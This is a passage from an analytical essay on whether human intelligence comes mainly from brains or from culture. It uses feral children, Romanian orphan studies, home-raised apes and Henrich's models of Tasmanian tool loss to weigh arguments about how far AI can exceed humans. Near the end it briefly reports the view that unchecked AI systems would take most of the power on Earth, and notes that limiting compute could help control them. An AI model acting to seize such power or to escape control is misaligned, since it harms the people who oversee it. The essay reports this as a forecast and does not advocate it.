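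Even the genuine cases are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the children were like before they were isolated. Parents may be more likely to abandon or lock away a child who already seems disabled. Philippe Pinel, the leading psychiatrist in Paris, examined Victor and judged him an incurable "idiot", in the language of the time. Genie's father believed that she was severely disabled, and researchers who studied her disagreed about whether he was right. In the comments on *How Smart Are Humans?*, an essay that uses feral children to argue about AI, one reader who had looked for good evidence reports that the only decently documented children might have had developmental disabilities. The essay's author concedes that Genie's case is hard to interpret regardless, because she was severely abused and had very little stimulation of any kind, as well as no language.

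If Victor and Genie were born with ordinary brains, the usual explanation for their failure to catch up is a critical period. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* distinguishes this from a sensitive period, when experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect on the brain. Missing experience during a critical period means the permanent loss of an ability. Common examples are poor vision after visual deprivation in infancy and difficulty with language after a childhood without it.

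This explanation fits poorly with the critique. Victor had a devoted teacher for five years, and Genie had a team of researchers around her. If only their surroundings had held them back, better surroundings should have fixed the problem. If they failed because a critical period had closed, then by that time the limit was in their brains, which could no longer use what people offered them.

### Romanian orphans adopted in Britain

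Much better evidence comes from Romania. When Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell in December 1989, foreigners discovered large numbers of young children in state institutions. They were often underfed and confined to cots, with hardly any toys or individual attention. British families adopted some of them between 1990 and 1992. The English and Romanian Adoptees study has since followed 165 of these adopted children, along with 52 children adopted within Britain who had not suffered deprivation.

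This study is far more informative than the story of Victor for two reasons. First, according to *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*, the Romanian children entered the institutions at an average age of about ten days, so an obvious disability is unlikely to be why their parents gave them up. Second, when the children left depended largely on political events. Some left at two weeks and others at 43 months, so the researchers could compare short stays with long ones.

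The children who spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees. Those who stayed longer had far higher rates of cognitive impairment, defined as an IQ below 80, at ages six and eleven. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports that this difference had disappeared by ages 22 to 25. These people had spent up to three and a half years in conditions close to the ones Chollet had in mind when he wrote that feral children can't recover, yet most of them did, at least by this measure.

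The long-stay group did not recover in every way. Many still had trouble with attention, were too friendly with strangers or showed autism-like behaviour, and emotional problems became much more common in adulthood. About 36% were unemployed, against 14% of the British adoptees. But 15 of them, roughly a fifth, never showed any of the problems the researchers tracked.

Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020), in *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, scanned the brains of 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones, when most were in their mid-twenties. The Romanian group's brains were on average 8.57% smaller than the British group's, or 1.13 standard deviations, which is a very large difference for a study of this kind. Within the Romanian group, each extra month in an institution was associated with a brain about 3 cubic centimetres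 smaller. At that rate, a child who left at three years old would have an adult brain about 90 cubic centimetres smaller than one who left at six months, even after both had spent more than twenty years in good homes.

Body height, birth weight and known genetic influences on head size did not explain this pattern. Poor nutrition is harder to rule out. About 69% of the children were badly underweight when they arrived. Mackes and colleagues found no strong link between weight and later brain volume, but they had no record of what the children had eaten.

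The Romanian group's average IQ was also 11 points lower. This can still be consistent with the recovery that Sonuga-Barke and colleagues had reported three years earlier, because they counted people with IQs below 80, and a group can have a much lower average than another with few members below that line. The scanned group was also a smaller subset. This suggests that most of the adoptees reached the normal range but did not, on average, fully catch up. In the most recent analysis, *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), the Romanian adoptees had an average IQ of 90 at age eleven, which tended to rise afterwards.

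By age eleven or twelve, 28 of the 165 Romanian adoptees showed marked autistic features. The researchers think deprivation caused these features, since they were much more common after long stays in institutions. Some modern writers think Victor was autistic and that his family abandoned him for that reason, but his autism-like behaviour doesn't show whether the disability or the isolation came first.

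### The Bucharest trial

The adoptees could still have differed in some way nobody measured, for instance if families chose the healthier babies first. Only random assignment rules that out. Nobody can randomly assign children to deprivation, as *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* points out, but researchers can randomly choose which deprived children to take out of it. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project did this in 2001.

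The team recruited 136 children with an average age of 22 months from six institutions in Bucharest. They left out children with genetic syndromes, signs of fetal alcohol syndrome or an unusually small or large head. They then drew names from a hat to decide which children would get foster care, as *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes. Half went to foster families whom the researchers had found, trained and paid, because Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time. The other half got the usual care, which generally meant staying longer in an institution. At the start, the two groups did not differ in mental development or head size, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*. The study also included a third group, made up of local children who had always lived with their families.

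NEJM Clinician summarises the scores at ages three and a half and four and a half. *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports on tests of the same participants at 18.

| Age | Care as usual | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 77.1 | 85.7 | 103.4 |
| 54 months | 73.3 | 81.0 | 109.3 |
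| 18 years | 64.7 | 73.5 | 94.8 |

The researchers used different tests at different ages, so the table is better for comparing groups at one age than for following a group over time. At 18, the estimated benefit of foster care was 9 IQ points, but with only 95 participants left in the two randomised groups, the range of uncertainty runs from about 1 point to 17. Humphreys and colleagues report the effect as 0.6 standard deviations, using the usual IQ standard deviation of 15 points. Scores in their own sample were more spread out, and by that measure the effect is 0.45 standard deviations. The true effect of leaving an institution is probably larger than the trial shows, because children in the usual-care group could also move to families when places became available.

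Nine points is a large effect for an intervention that ended when the children were four and a half, since most programmes that raise children's test scores lose much of their effect within a few years. But the foster-care group was still about 21 points below the children who had never lived in an institution. Some of that gap may come from differences before birth or between families, because nobody assigned children to the never-institutionalised group at random.

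*Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the latest follow-up, in which Megan Hare and colleagues assessed how well 93 of the original participants could communicate, look after themselves and get on with others at nearly 19. On average, those assigned to foster care functioned like 15.2-year-olds, and those assigned to usual care like 12.5-year-olds.

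Neither Romanian study establishes a critical period for intelligence. In Bucharest, children who reached a foster family before the age of two had improved more by 42 months, but the advantage was no longer significant a year later. At 18, earlier placement was again associated with somewhat higher IQ, though only weakly. In both studies, nearly all the children entered an institution soon after birth, so those who left late had also been there longest. The effect of the age at which deprivation happened therefore can't be separated from the effect of how long it lasted.

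The foster care programme aimed to give children good care, not to raise their IQ. The children's attachment to their caregivers at three and a half statistically accounted for 71% of the programme's effect on IQ at 18. Humphreys and colleagues can't exclude better food or schools as causes. But if they are right about attachment, these children had mainly lacked an adult who reliably looked after them. Such an adult is part of a child's environment, but is very different from the stored knowledge that Chollet emphasises.

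### Deprivation changes the brain as well

By the time anyone scanned these children, their brains were smaller than those of children who hadn't been deprived. In the analysis by Mackes and colleagues, brain volume statistically accounted for about half of the 11-point gap in IQ. In terms of the earlier illustration with two inputs, deprivation lowers the quality of both the brain and the surroundings, so a low score can't be attributed to either one alone.

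The Bucharest trial has the same problem, except that here better surroundings improved the brain. *The impact of out-of-home care on brain development* reports scans showing less grey matter, which contains most of the brain's cell bodies, in both groups that had lived in institutions. But the white matter, which carries signals between regions, had partly recovered in the children who went to foster families. Even assigning surroundings at random can't keep the brain constant, because surroundings have much of their effect on a child by changing the brain.

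Neither result shows that brain size is the whole explanation. Head circumference did not account for the benefit of foster care in Bucharest, although it is only a crude measure of the brain. Among the adoptees in Britain, *A Prospective Study of the Impact of Severe Childhood Deprivation* found smaller white-matter tracts but no sign that their fine structure was disturbed.

### Deaf children who made a language

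If isolated children fail to develop language, it may be because they have no one to copy it from. Deaf children in Nicaragua provide a rare test of this idea, because they had company but no language to copy.

Until the 1970s most deaf Nicaraguans grew up among hearing relatives who knew no sign language. They communicated with home sign, gestures that a deaf child and the family improvise. A special school opened in Managua in 1977, and within a few years several hundred deaf children and teenagers were attending it and a second school. Their teachers concentrated on lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success. But the pupils pooled their gestures in the playground and on the buses. Younger children who joined later adopted this improvised system and made it much more regular, and it is now a full language with its own grammar.

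Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek observed part of this process in a 2004 study. They asked signers of different ages to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. The oldest signers mostly showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, much as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture. Those who had joined the community later tended to make one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs can be combined in new ways, which is how speakers and signers of every known language can express so much with a limited vocabulary.

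No adult had taught the younger children to do this, and the older signers they learned from mostly didn't do it, so the children must have supplied it themselves. This is strong evidence that a child's brain does more than absorb what its culture contains. However, children at home with hearing families did not get this far, so a community was also necessary, as were new groups of young children who could build on what the older ones had made.

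Some abilities do seem to depend on knowledge from other people. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a sign language and still used home sign. They had jobs and friends and handled money, but they had no words for numbers. They often made mistakes when asked to show or match the exact number of objects in a group of more than three, even though they lived among people who could count. An isolated child lacks both language and counting, but children together can apparently create much of a language, while human societies took a long time to invent counting.

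### Needing an input

Yudkowsky answers the argument from feral children with a comparison to sight. The visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see, develops badly without light in childhood, but nobody concludes from this that the light contains the design for vision. He argues that if it did, and the cortex were a blank slate that adapted to its input, a human visual cortex should easily learn to use an octopus's eyes.

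His explanation is that a species tends to evolve genes that depend on whatever is always present in its environment. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, for example, but our distant ancestors ate so much fruit that they lost the ability without harm. People now get scurvy if their food lacks vitamin C, but that doesn't mean the food contains the plan for healthy gums.

Yudkowsky suggests that if one childhood in ten had passed in total darkness, evolution could have found another way to wire up vision, such as a retina that sends the brain simple imaginary shapes. Something similar happens before a mammal's eyes open, when waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina and help to organise the visual system. Human children nearly always grow up around other humans, so there was no comparable selection pressure to cope with a childhood alone. Their failure in isolation therefore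 doesn't show whether a mind could be designed to do without company, since engineers can build things that evolution never produced, such as vehicles with wheels.

The comparison with light is limited because light gives a baby only examples of edges and movement, while other people also give a child words, numbers and ways of making things, which are not in the genes. The Nicaraguan adults without number words lacked something that other people really do store. Yudkowsky shows that children could need company even if most of the machinery of thought is in the brain. He doesn't show how much of it is there, and the cases of isolated children can't settle that. They also can't settle whether the critique is right, because none of these children had both a better brain than usual and a good home.

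*How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that, since feral children don't seem much better than animals at solving problems, humans may be only somewhat cleverer than other primates and owe most of their lead to language. Language might then be a one-off gain that AI can't repeat. The evidence about feral children is too poor to support much of this. A reader of the essay also objects that people can learn physics with the right training and animals can't, which suggests that human and animal brains differ a good deal. A more direct test is to raise an ape like a human child, which several families have tried.

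## Apes raised in human homes

Stories of wild children fascinated the American psychologist Winthrop Kellogg. He couldn't abandon a child in the wilderness, so he decided to reverse the experiment and bring a young animal into a human family, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Guy Simultaneously Raised a Chimp and a Baby*. An ape in a human home has the rich surroundings that an isolated child lacks, but its brain is about a third the size of ours.

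### Gua and Viki

In June 1931 Kellogg and his wife Luella began raising Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, alongside their ten-month-old son Donald. Time's *Babe & Ape* (1933) reports that the couple spent every day from seven in the morning until half past six dressing, feeding, cuddling, weighing and testing the two infants. Gua walked upright, recognised herself in a mirror and took an interest in picture books before Donald did. She was also better at first at understanding spoken commands, but according to an account quoted in Isegoria's *Ape and Child* (2006), Donald caught up halfway through the experiment and then overtook her.

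The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months without explaining why. Gua had not learned to say any words, while Donald had begun to imitate her noises, which may have alarmed his parents. The Kelloggs concluded that Gua had behaved like a human child except where her body and brain prevented it. Nine months is too short to establish Smithsonian magazine's stronger claim that she hit a cognitive wall, and she was only about 16 months old when she left. Chimpanzees develop faster than humans in infancy, which probably explains some of Gua's early lead.

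Keith and Catherine Hayes adopted a chimpanzee, Viki, a few days after her birth and kept her for six years. They trained her to speak by shaping her lips with their fingers and rewarding her for sounds close to the right ones. She learned four words: "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up". According to *How Animals Communicate*, her words were hoarse, often inaudible, and sometimes attached to the wrong object.

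The traditional explanation, given in Mississippi State University's *Language and Communication*, is that a chimpanzee's vocal anatomy makes human speech all but impossible. If so, Viki's failure would reveal little about her brain. But in 2016 Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues used X-ray video of a macaque to work out which sounds its throat and mouth could make, and found that the range was wide enough for intelligible speech. They concluded that monkeys have a vocal tract capable of speech but lack the brain to control it. The same may well be true of apes.

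### Washoe, Nim and the dispute over sentences

Chimpanzees are good with their hands, so Allen and Beatrix Gardner, psychologists in Nevada, tried American Sign Language instead of speech. Washoe, a ten-month-old chimpanzee, joined them in June 1966. After four years she could use 132 signs, according to Macmillan's *Do Other Species Have Language?*. She produced her most famous phrase, "water" followed by "bird", when someone pointed out a swan and asked what it was.

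Herbert Terrace of Columbia University wanted to know whether an ape could combine words into sentences. From the age of two weeks, his chimpanzee Nim lived with people who signed to him and to each other. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) reports that Nim learned 125 signs, and that his teachers wrote down more than 19,000 of his combinations of signs over about a year and a half.

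At first these combinations looked like grammar. Nim signed "more" before another sign 974 times and after one 124 times. He put verbs such as "tickle" and "hug" before "me" or "Nim" 788 times and after them 158 times. A simple habit of putting certain signs first couldn't explain the pattern.

But the average length of Nim's utterances stayed at around one and a half signs for 19 months, whereas in children, hearing or deaf, it climbs steadily from the same starting point. His longer utterances were mostly repetition. His most common combination of four signs was "eat drink eat drink", and his longest, of 16 signs, began "give orange me give eat orange me eat orange". Videotapes then showed that his teachers' preceding signs had prompted most of his signing, and that he interrupted them far more than a child interrupts an adult.

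Terrace and colleagues found similar patterns in films of other signing apes and concluded that none of the apes had shown any grammar. They argued that Washoe's "water bird" could be two separate answers, since both water and a bird were in front of her and people often asked her to name things.

Defenders of the signing projects replied that Nim had been taught badly, with dozens of teachers and a lot of drilling in a bare classroom. Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager studied Nim after he had left Columbia and reported in 1989 that he signed far more on his own initiative when people chatted with him than when they drilled him. This weakens the charge that he merely echoed his teachers, but it doesn't explain why his combinations of signs stayed so short.

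### Kanzi

An ape might also make a sign without understanding it. Savage-Rumbaugh, McDonald and colleagues raised this doubt about Loulis, Washoe's adopted infant, who picked up signs without human training. Nobody had checked whether he knew what the signs referred to. Comprehension tests avoid this problem, and the bonobo Kanzi became their best-known subject.

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh tried to teach Kanzi's adoptive mother to communicate with lexigrams, printed symbols that each stand for a word. The mother made little progress, but Kanzi, who was usually playing nearby, began to use the symbols without lessons. He also seemed to follow spoken English.

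In a study published in 1993, Savage-Rumbaugh and her team gave the same 660 spoken requests to Kanzi, aged eight, and Alia, a girl of about two. The requests were new to both and typically involved fetching something from a particular place or putting one object in another. In most trials the speaker was out of sight and couldn't give hints. Kanzi carried out about 72% of the requests correctly and Alia about 66%.

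The linguist Robert Truswell later reanalysed the data and found that Kanzi did badly on requests that named two objects joined by "and". He got about 22% of them right, compared with about 68% for Alia, and his usual mistake was to deal with one object and ignore the other. Savage-Rumbaugh blamed Kanzi's short-term memory, while Truswell thinks Kanzi understood words and their order but didn't group them into phrases. A child of Alia's age will usually be speaking in complex sentences within a couple of years, but Kanzi, who lived to 44, never did.

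### What a human upbringing added

Human company changes apes. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, write that every ape raised in unusually close contact with people learns to point, which observers have very rarely seen wild apes do. According to *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, apes raised this way are also better than others at choosing a rake that will work, and such rearing and training alter the connections in their brains. The Romanian orphans' surroundings also changed their brains.

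Growing up in human homes did not teach apes to speak at all. Leavens and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of claims about human superiority, accept that hearing speech all day doesn't make an ape talk, and call this a true difference between the species. Apes also seem unable, or nearly unable, to learn grammar.

In the earlier two-input illustration, an ordinary adult today scores 100 for both brain and surroundings. Suppose an ape's brain scores 30, and moving into a human home raises its surroundings from 10 to 100. Its output then rises from 10 to 30 under the strict ceiling, and from 17 to 55 under mutual support. Both formulas predict a large gain that still leaves the ape well below a human, which is roughly what the families saw. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that surroundings determine nearly all of intelligence, since these apes had language, teachers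 and tools all around them. They can't be used to tell whether a brain better than ours would gain anything from today's surroundings, because even under the strict ceiling, the ape's brain is what limits its output in a human home.

No one is likely to repeat these experiments with more animals. Some of the apes suffered badly after their human families gave them up, and many researchers now consider it unethical to raise apes this way.

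### One set of tests for apes and toddlers

The home-raised apes were few and unusual. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) instead compared large groups, testing 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and 105 German children aged two and a half.

Comparing children with apes can help test two explanations of human intelligence. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, our larger brains make us better at everything, including memory, learning and planning. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and children use these skills to learn everything else from their culture. If the second hypothesis is right, there should be an age, before schooling has had much effect, when children are well ahead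 of apes socially but no better with physical objects.

Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included tracking a reward hidden under moving cups and choosing the larger of two amounts. In the social learning task, an experimenter demonstrated a trick for getting a reward out of a tube, then let the participant try.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
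|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Cause and effect | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Following gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks children averaged 74% and chimpanzees 36%. Excluding the social learning task, which each participant attempted only three times, reduces the children's lead from 38 points to 20.

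Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks overall but differed on some of them. Far more chimpanzees than children succeeded in using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%). Children were better at using a rattle or a bump under a cloth to work out where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues therefore concede that the special human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

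### Was the comparison fair?

Leavens and colleagues argue that nobody can attribute the difference between the children's and the apes' results to evolution, because the two groups also differed in upbringing, testing conditions and age. The children came from families and had seen people point at things all their lives, while most of the apes had grown up in institutions. The apes took the tests in enclosures, and the children took them in a laboratory with a parent beside them. The children were two years old, and the apes were between three and 21. Leavens and colleagues compare the evolutionary explanation to early IQ testing in the United States, when psychologists attributed immigrants' low scores to heredity rather than to unfamiliarity with English.

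Herrmann's team had considered whether shyness might explain the sanctuary apes' low social scores. This is unlikely, because the apes had grown up in close contact with human carers and approached new objects and people more boldly than the children did. But the carers fed the apes without bringing them up as parents bring up a child.

Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, tested whether upbringing made the difference by comparing apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories with apes that people had raised in a setting rich in communication. The apes raised by people did significantly better, especially at communication, and their results were very similar to those of the two-year-olds in the 2007 study. This is good evidence that the 2007 study underestimated what apes can do. It doesn't mean the species are equal, though, because there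 are very few such apes, their daily routine often included language tests, and they needed years of it to match toddlers.

In 2014, Victoria Wobber and colleagues controlled for age by testing children and apes who were all between two and four. At two, the children were ahead only on the social tasks. By four, they were also ahead on the physical tasks, while the apes had stayed at about the level of two-year-olds. The tie on physical tasks that Herrmann's team found therefore seems to be a stage that children pass through. The children may have pulled ahead because they had absorbed two more years of culture or because the human brain takes longer to develop, so the result fits either explanation of human intelligence.

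Other researchers have since given the battery to more species, and the results cast doubt on what it measures. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 13 macaques and five baboons scored about as well as the great apes on most tasks. A macaque's brain is roughly a sixth the size of a chimpanzee's. Parrots often did no better than chance but matched chimpanzees on the social tasks, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*.

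When animals that are mostly guessing score as well as chimpanzees, the tasks are probably too hard for either to show what it can do, so their equal scores are weak evidence that brain size matters little. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too hard because developmental psychologists designed many of them to study specifically human skills. They also suspect that some of the physical tasks were too easy to separate monkeys from apes. If so, the equal scores of chimpanzees and toddlers on those tasks are less informative too.

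### If language explains the gap

The argument that intelligence could rise far above the human level usually starts from the gap between apes and humans. The AI researcher Joar Skalse questioned this argument in *How Smart Are Humans?*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong that he labelled free speculation.

Skalse considers the possibility that humans have an inborn ability for complex language that other species lack, but are otherwise only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. Language makes cumulative culture possible, so these humans could still develop a space programme. If this is right, we might get "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". A species can acquire language only once, so the gap in achievement between humans and other primates would be poor evidence that another step of the same size is available.

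According to Skalse, orangutans with language but no other improvement might eventually outcompete humans without it. This can't be tested directly, but deaf Nicaraguans who grew up using only home sign provide some relevant evidence. They held jobs and handled money without an established language, which no home-raised ape has come close to doing. This suggests that humans have large advantages besides language. The evidence is imperfect, because home sign is a simple form of language and these people lived among others who could speak.

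One reader replied that communication "takes place in the brain not the kidneys", so it is wrong to subtract language before comparing intelligence. The home-raised apes support this reply. Viki, Nim and Kanzi had as much access to language as a child does, but their brains could not make full use of it. This is a serious problem for anyone who credits human achievements to culture instead of brains. It is less of a problem for Skalse, who already treats language as inborn and claims that this particular improvement to the brain can't happen twice.

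Kanzi could understand hundreds of new requests, and Nim could name things but hardly combine signs. If apes have part of the ability for language, it looks more like something that comes in degrees, and a mind could have more of it than humans do. But language may instead depend on a single crucial step, the ability to group words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases without limit. Truswell's finding that Kanzi failed at even the simplest grouping fits this view, which is close to Noam Chomsky's.

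Another reply is that brains evolve over hundreds of thousands of years, while culture can transform a species' way of life in a few thousand. The first species able to accumulate knowledge will therefore fill the planet before evolution has had much time to improve its brain further. A reader of the essay quotes a saying that humans are "as stupid as they can be while still taking over the world", since otherwise they would have done it earlier. The least capable brain sufficient for civilisation is very unlikely to also be close to the best possible brain.

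This seems the strongest of the replies, although it doesn't show how far intelligence could exceed ours. It may also exaggerate how new we are to culture. Our ancestors probably had language for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and evolution could have improved their brains considerably in that time. The argument is safer for programming and advanced mathematics, which are far too recent for evolution to have adapted anyone to them.

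Skalse answers that extracting knowledge from data requires some minimum amount of computation, as every computational task does, and that human brains may already be fairly close to that minimum. We don't know whether they are. Even if they are, Skalse agrees that machines would have great advantages in speed, memory and copying, and expects that AI systems left unchecked would end up with most of the power on Earth. But people could control the process more easily if AI improved mainly by using more memory, data and processors, rather than by finding ever better ways to think, because they could slow it down by limiting the supply of those things.

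## Stranded explorers and islands that lost their tools

An ape raised in a human home has human surroundings without a human brain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases of the reverse, in which people with ordinary human brains lacked knowledge that their neighbours or ancestors relied on to survive. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, he uses these cases to argue that humans owe their success to cumulative culture. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, are sympathetic to this general view. They read him as claiming that the products of culture, rather than individual intelligence, let people live in so many different habitats.

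### Explorers who starved where other people lived

In December 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke, William Wills and two other men left a depot at Cooper Creek, in the dry interior of Australia, for the north coast. One died on the way back. Burke, Wills and John King reached the depot in April 1861, a few hours after the men waiting for them had left. The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose hard spore cases can be ground into flour. After a quarrel over a theft, Burke drove the Yandruwandha off with gunfire.

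The three men gathered and ground nardoo for themselves. They ate several pounds a day but grew weaker. Wills wrote in his diary that he relished it but that it seemed to give no nourishment. He and Burke died in mid-1861. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party came in September.

Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. In 1994 John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed that this had poisoned the explorers, and that the Yandruwandha avoided the danger by preparing the plant in steps that included roasting it and mixing the flour with water. Nobody can be sure the enzyme killed the explorers, because nardoo also has little food value and the men were already exhausted, badly clothed and probably short of vitamin C.

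If the vitamin explanation is right, the problem was hard to solve by thinking. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes a similar example of Henrich's. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, but people can eat it safely if they leach and toast it thoroughly. Someone who skips some of the processing may notice nothing, because cyanide in amounts too small to taste does its damage over years. A clever newcomer might well decide that the extra steps were unnecessary.

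King's survival comes close to a controlled comparison, because his companions changed while his brain stayed the same. But the explorers had a chance to stay friends with the Yandruwandha and copy exactly what they did, and Burke ruined it. So the others died partly from ignorance and partly from bad judgement, and a better brain might provide better judgement.

Sir John Franklin's much larger expedition sailed from Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. Three of its 129 men died in the first winter, and later in 1846 ice trapped its two ships near King William Island, in Arctic Canada. In April 1848 the 105 survivors abandoned the ships and walked south. All of them died, in a region where Inuit families had long lived by hunting seals at breathing holes in the ice. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903 with six companions. He learned from the local Inuit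 how to dress and travel, and survived in good health.

Franklin's men probably suffered from scurvy and other diseases, and perhaps from lead poisoning, though researchers dispute that. Inuit hunted there in small groups and sometimes starved, so 105 weak men arriving together might not have found enough food even with Inuit skills. Amundsen, by contrast, had seven people to feed and a well-stocked ship.

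Luck and location can also decide such cases. *Life around the North Water ecosystem* (Hastrup, Andersen and colleagues, 2018) describes how the American explorer Adolphus Greely was stranded off Ellesmere Island in the 1880s, where 19 of his party of 25 died. No Inuit lived there at the time, and Greenlanders still dreaded the place in 1951, when a French geographer asked some of them to take him across. They went, and found plenty of seals.

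These stories show that people with normal adult brains, a European education and a few months to learn can't replace knowledge that took generations to collect. That is good evidence against the view that intelligence alone is enough. The stories don't show how much a better brain would add, because the explorers' brains were no better than their hosts'.

### The Polar Inuit

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-west Greenland are a more telling case because they knew their environment and had generations to solve its problems. In Henrich's account, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The survivors lived without these tools for about forty years, until visitors taught them the lost skills.

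The epidemic doesn't fit the dates. Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018), in *Introducing the North Water*, report that the Inughuit already had no bows, kayaks or fish spears when outsiders reached them in the late 1810s. Their ancestors had brought kayaks and large skin boats to Greenland around 1250 and hunted whales. Then the climate cooled, and from the seventeenth century the Inughuit lost contact with everyone else. The British explorer John Ross, who met them in 1818, noted that they believed they were alone in the universe. They may have nearly died out at some point. Later explorers counted 140 people in the 1850s and about 100 in the early 1860s, and foreign diseases probably caused part of that decline.

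The visitors came from Baffin Island in Canada. According to *Living in an oasis*, their leader, Qillarsuaq, had fled north after killing two people, and joined the Inughuit in the early 1860s. The group numbered about 16. In 1903 one of them told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that they had taught the Inughuit to shoot reindeer with bows, spear salmon, hunt from kayaks and build snow houses with long entrance tunnels. The Baffin Islanders adopted the Inughuit sledge because it was better than their own.

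The Inughuit probably still needed at least some of these tools, since they learned to use the bow as soon as somebody showed them how. The same Baffin Islander said that the country was full of reindeer and salmon that the Inughuit had no means of catching. This witness was one of the teachers, talking forty years later, and may have exaggerated, but the biologist Christian Vibe also concluded that the cold, dry weather between about 1810 and 1860 had suited the reindeer. The Inughuit may have had less need for kayaks, because the sea is frozen for most of the year, and little driftwood reaches that coast to build them with.

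About a hundred people with a strong reason to invent the bow went at least two generations without it. They relearned it quickly, which suggests that nothing was wrong with their brains. Hastrup and colleagues add that poorer tools may have reduced the population by making hunting harder. If so, the loss of people and the loss of knowledge could each have made the other worse.

### Henrich's model of Tasmania

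Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled this idea mathematically using a bigger island, Tasmania. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, when it was joined to Australia, and rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich writes that when Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had the simplest technology of any people then known. Their whole toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn canoes.

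Some of the difference arose because Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also disappeared from Tasmanian sites, although one archaeologist thinks the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals.

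Henrich considers climate a poor explanation for the Tasmanians' loss of tools, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder place and ate much the same animals, yet had bows, harpoons, fishing nets and bark canoes with paddles. Making one of their arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

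In Henrich's model, N people learn a skill by trying to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short by roughly *a*, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. But the results vary, with a spread *b*, so a few learners surpass that person through luck or a successful experiment. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose average is 0.577*b* above its peak.

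Two quantities then decide whether skill rises or falls. The best person in a group of N is better than the group's average by *b* × ln N. Here ln N is the natural logarithm, which grows by about 0.7 each time the group doubles. The learners who copy that person end up, on average, *a* − 0.577*b* below them. Subtracting the loss from the lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

change = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln N)

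Skill declines if the number of learners, N, is less than e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577). For a skill with *a*/*b* = 7, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. Skill improves from one generation to the next in a larger group, but in a smaller one even the luckiest learner usually fails to match the old master.

Henrich estimates N for Tasmania at about 800. He leaves out children, the elderly and one sex, because men and women had different crafts. The table compares a group of 800 with one of 4,000, with *b* set to 1.

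| *a*/*b* (difficulty) | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

In the model, when a group shrinks from 4,000 to 800, its easy skills keep improving, but more slowly, while a skill of difficulty 8 starts to decay. Henrich points out that Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools disappeared. The model also explains why useful tools might never return. Someone may reinvent the barbed spear, but if there are too few learners, later generations make worse and worse copies until the spear disappears again.

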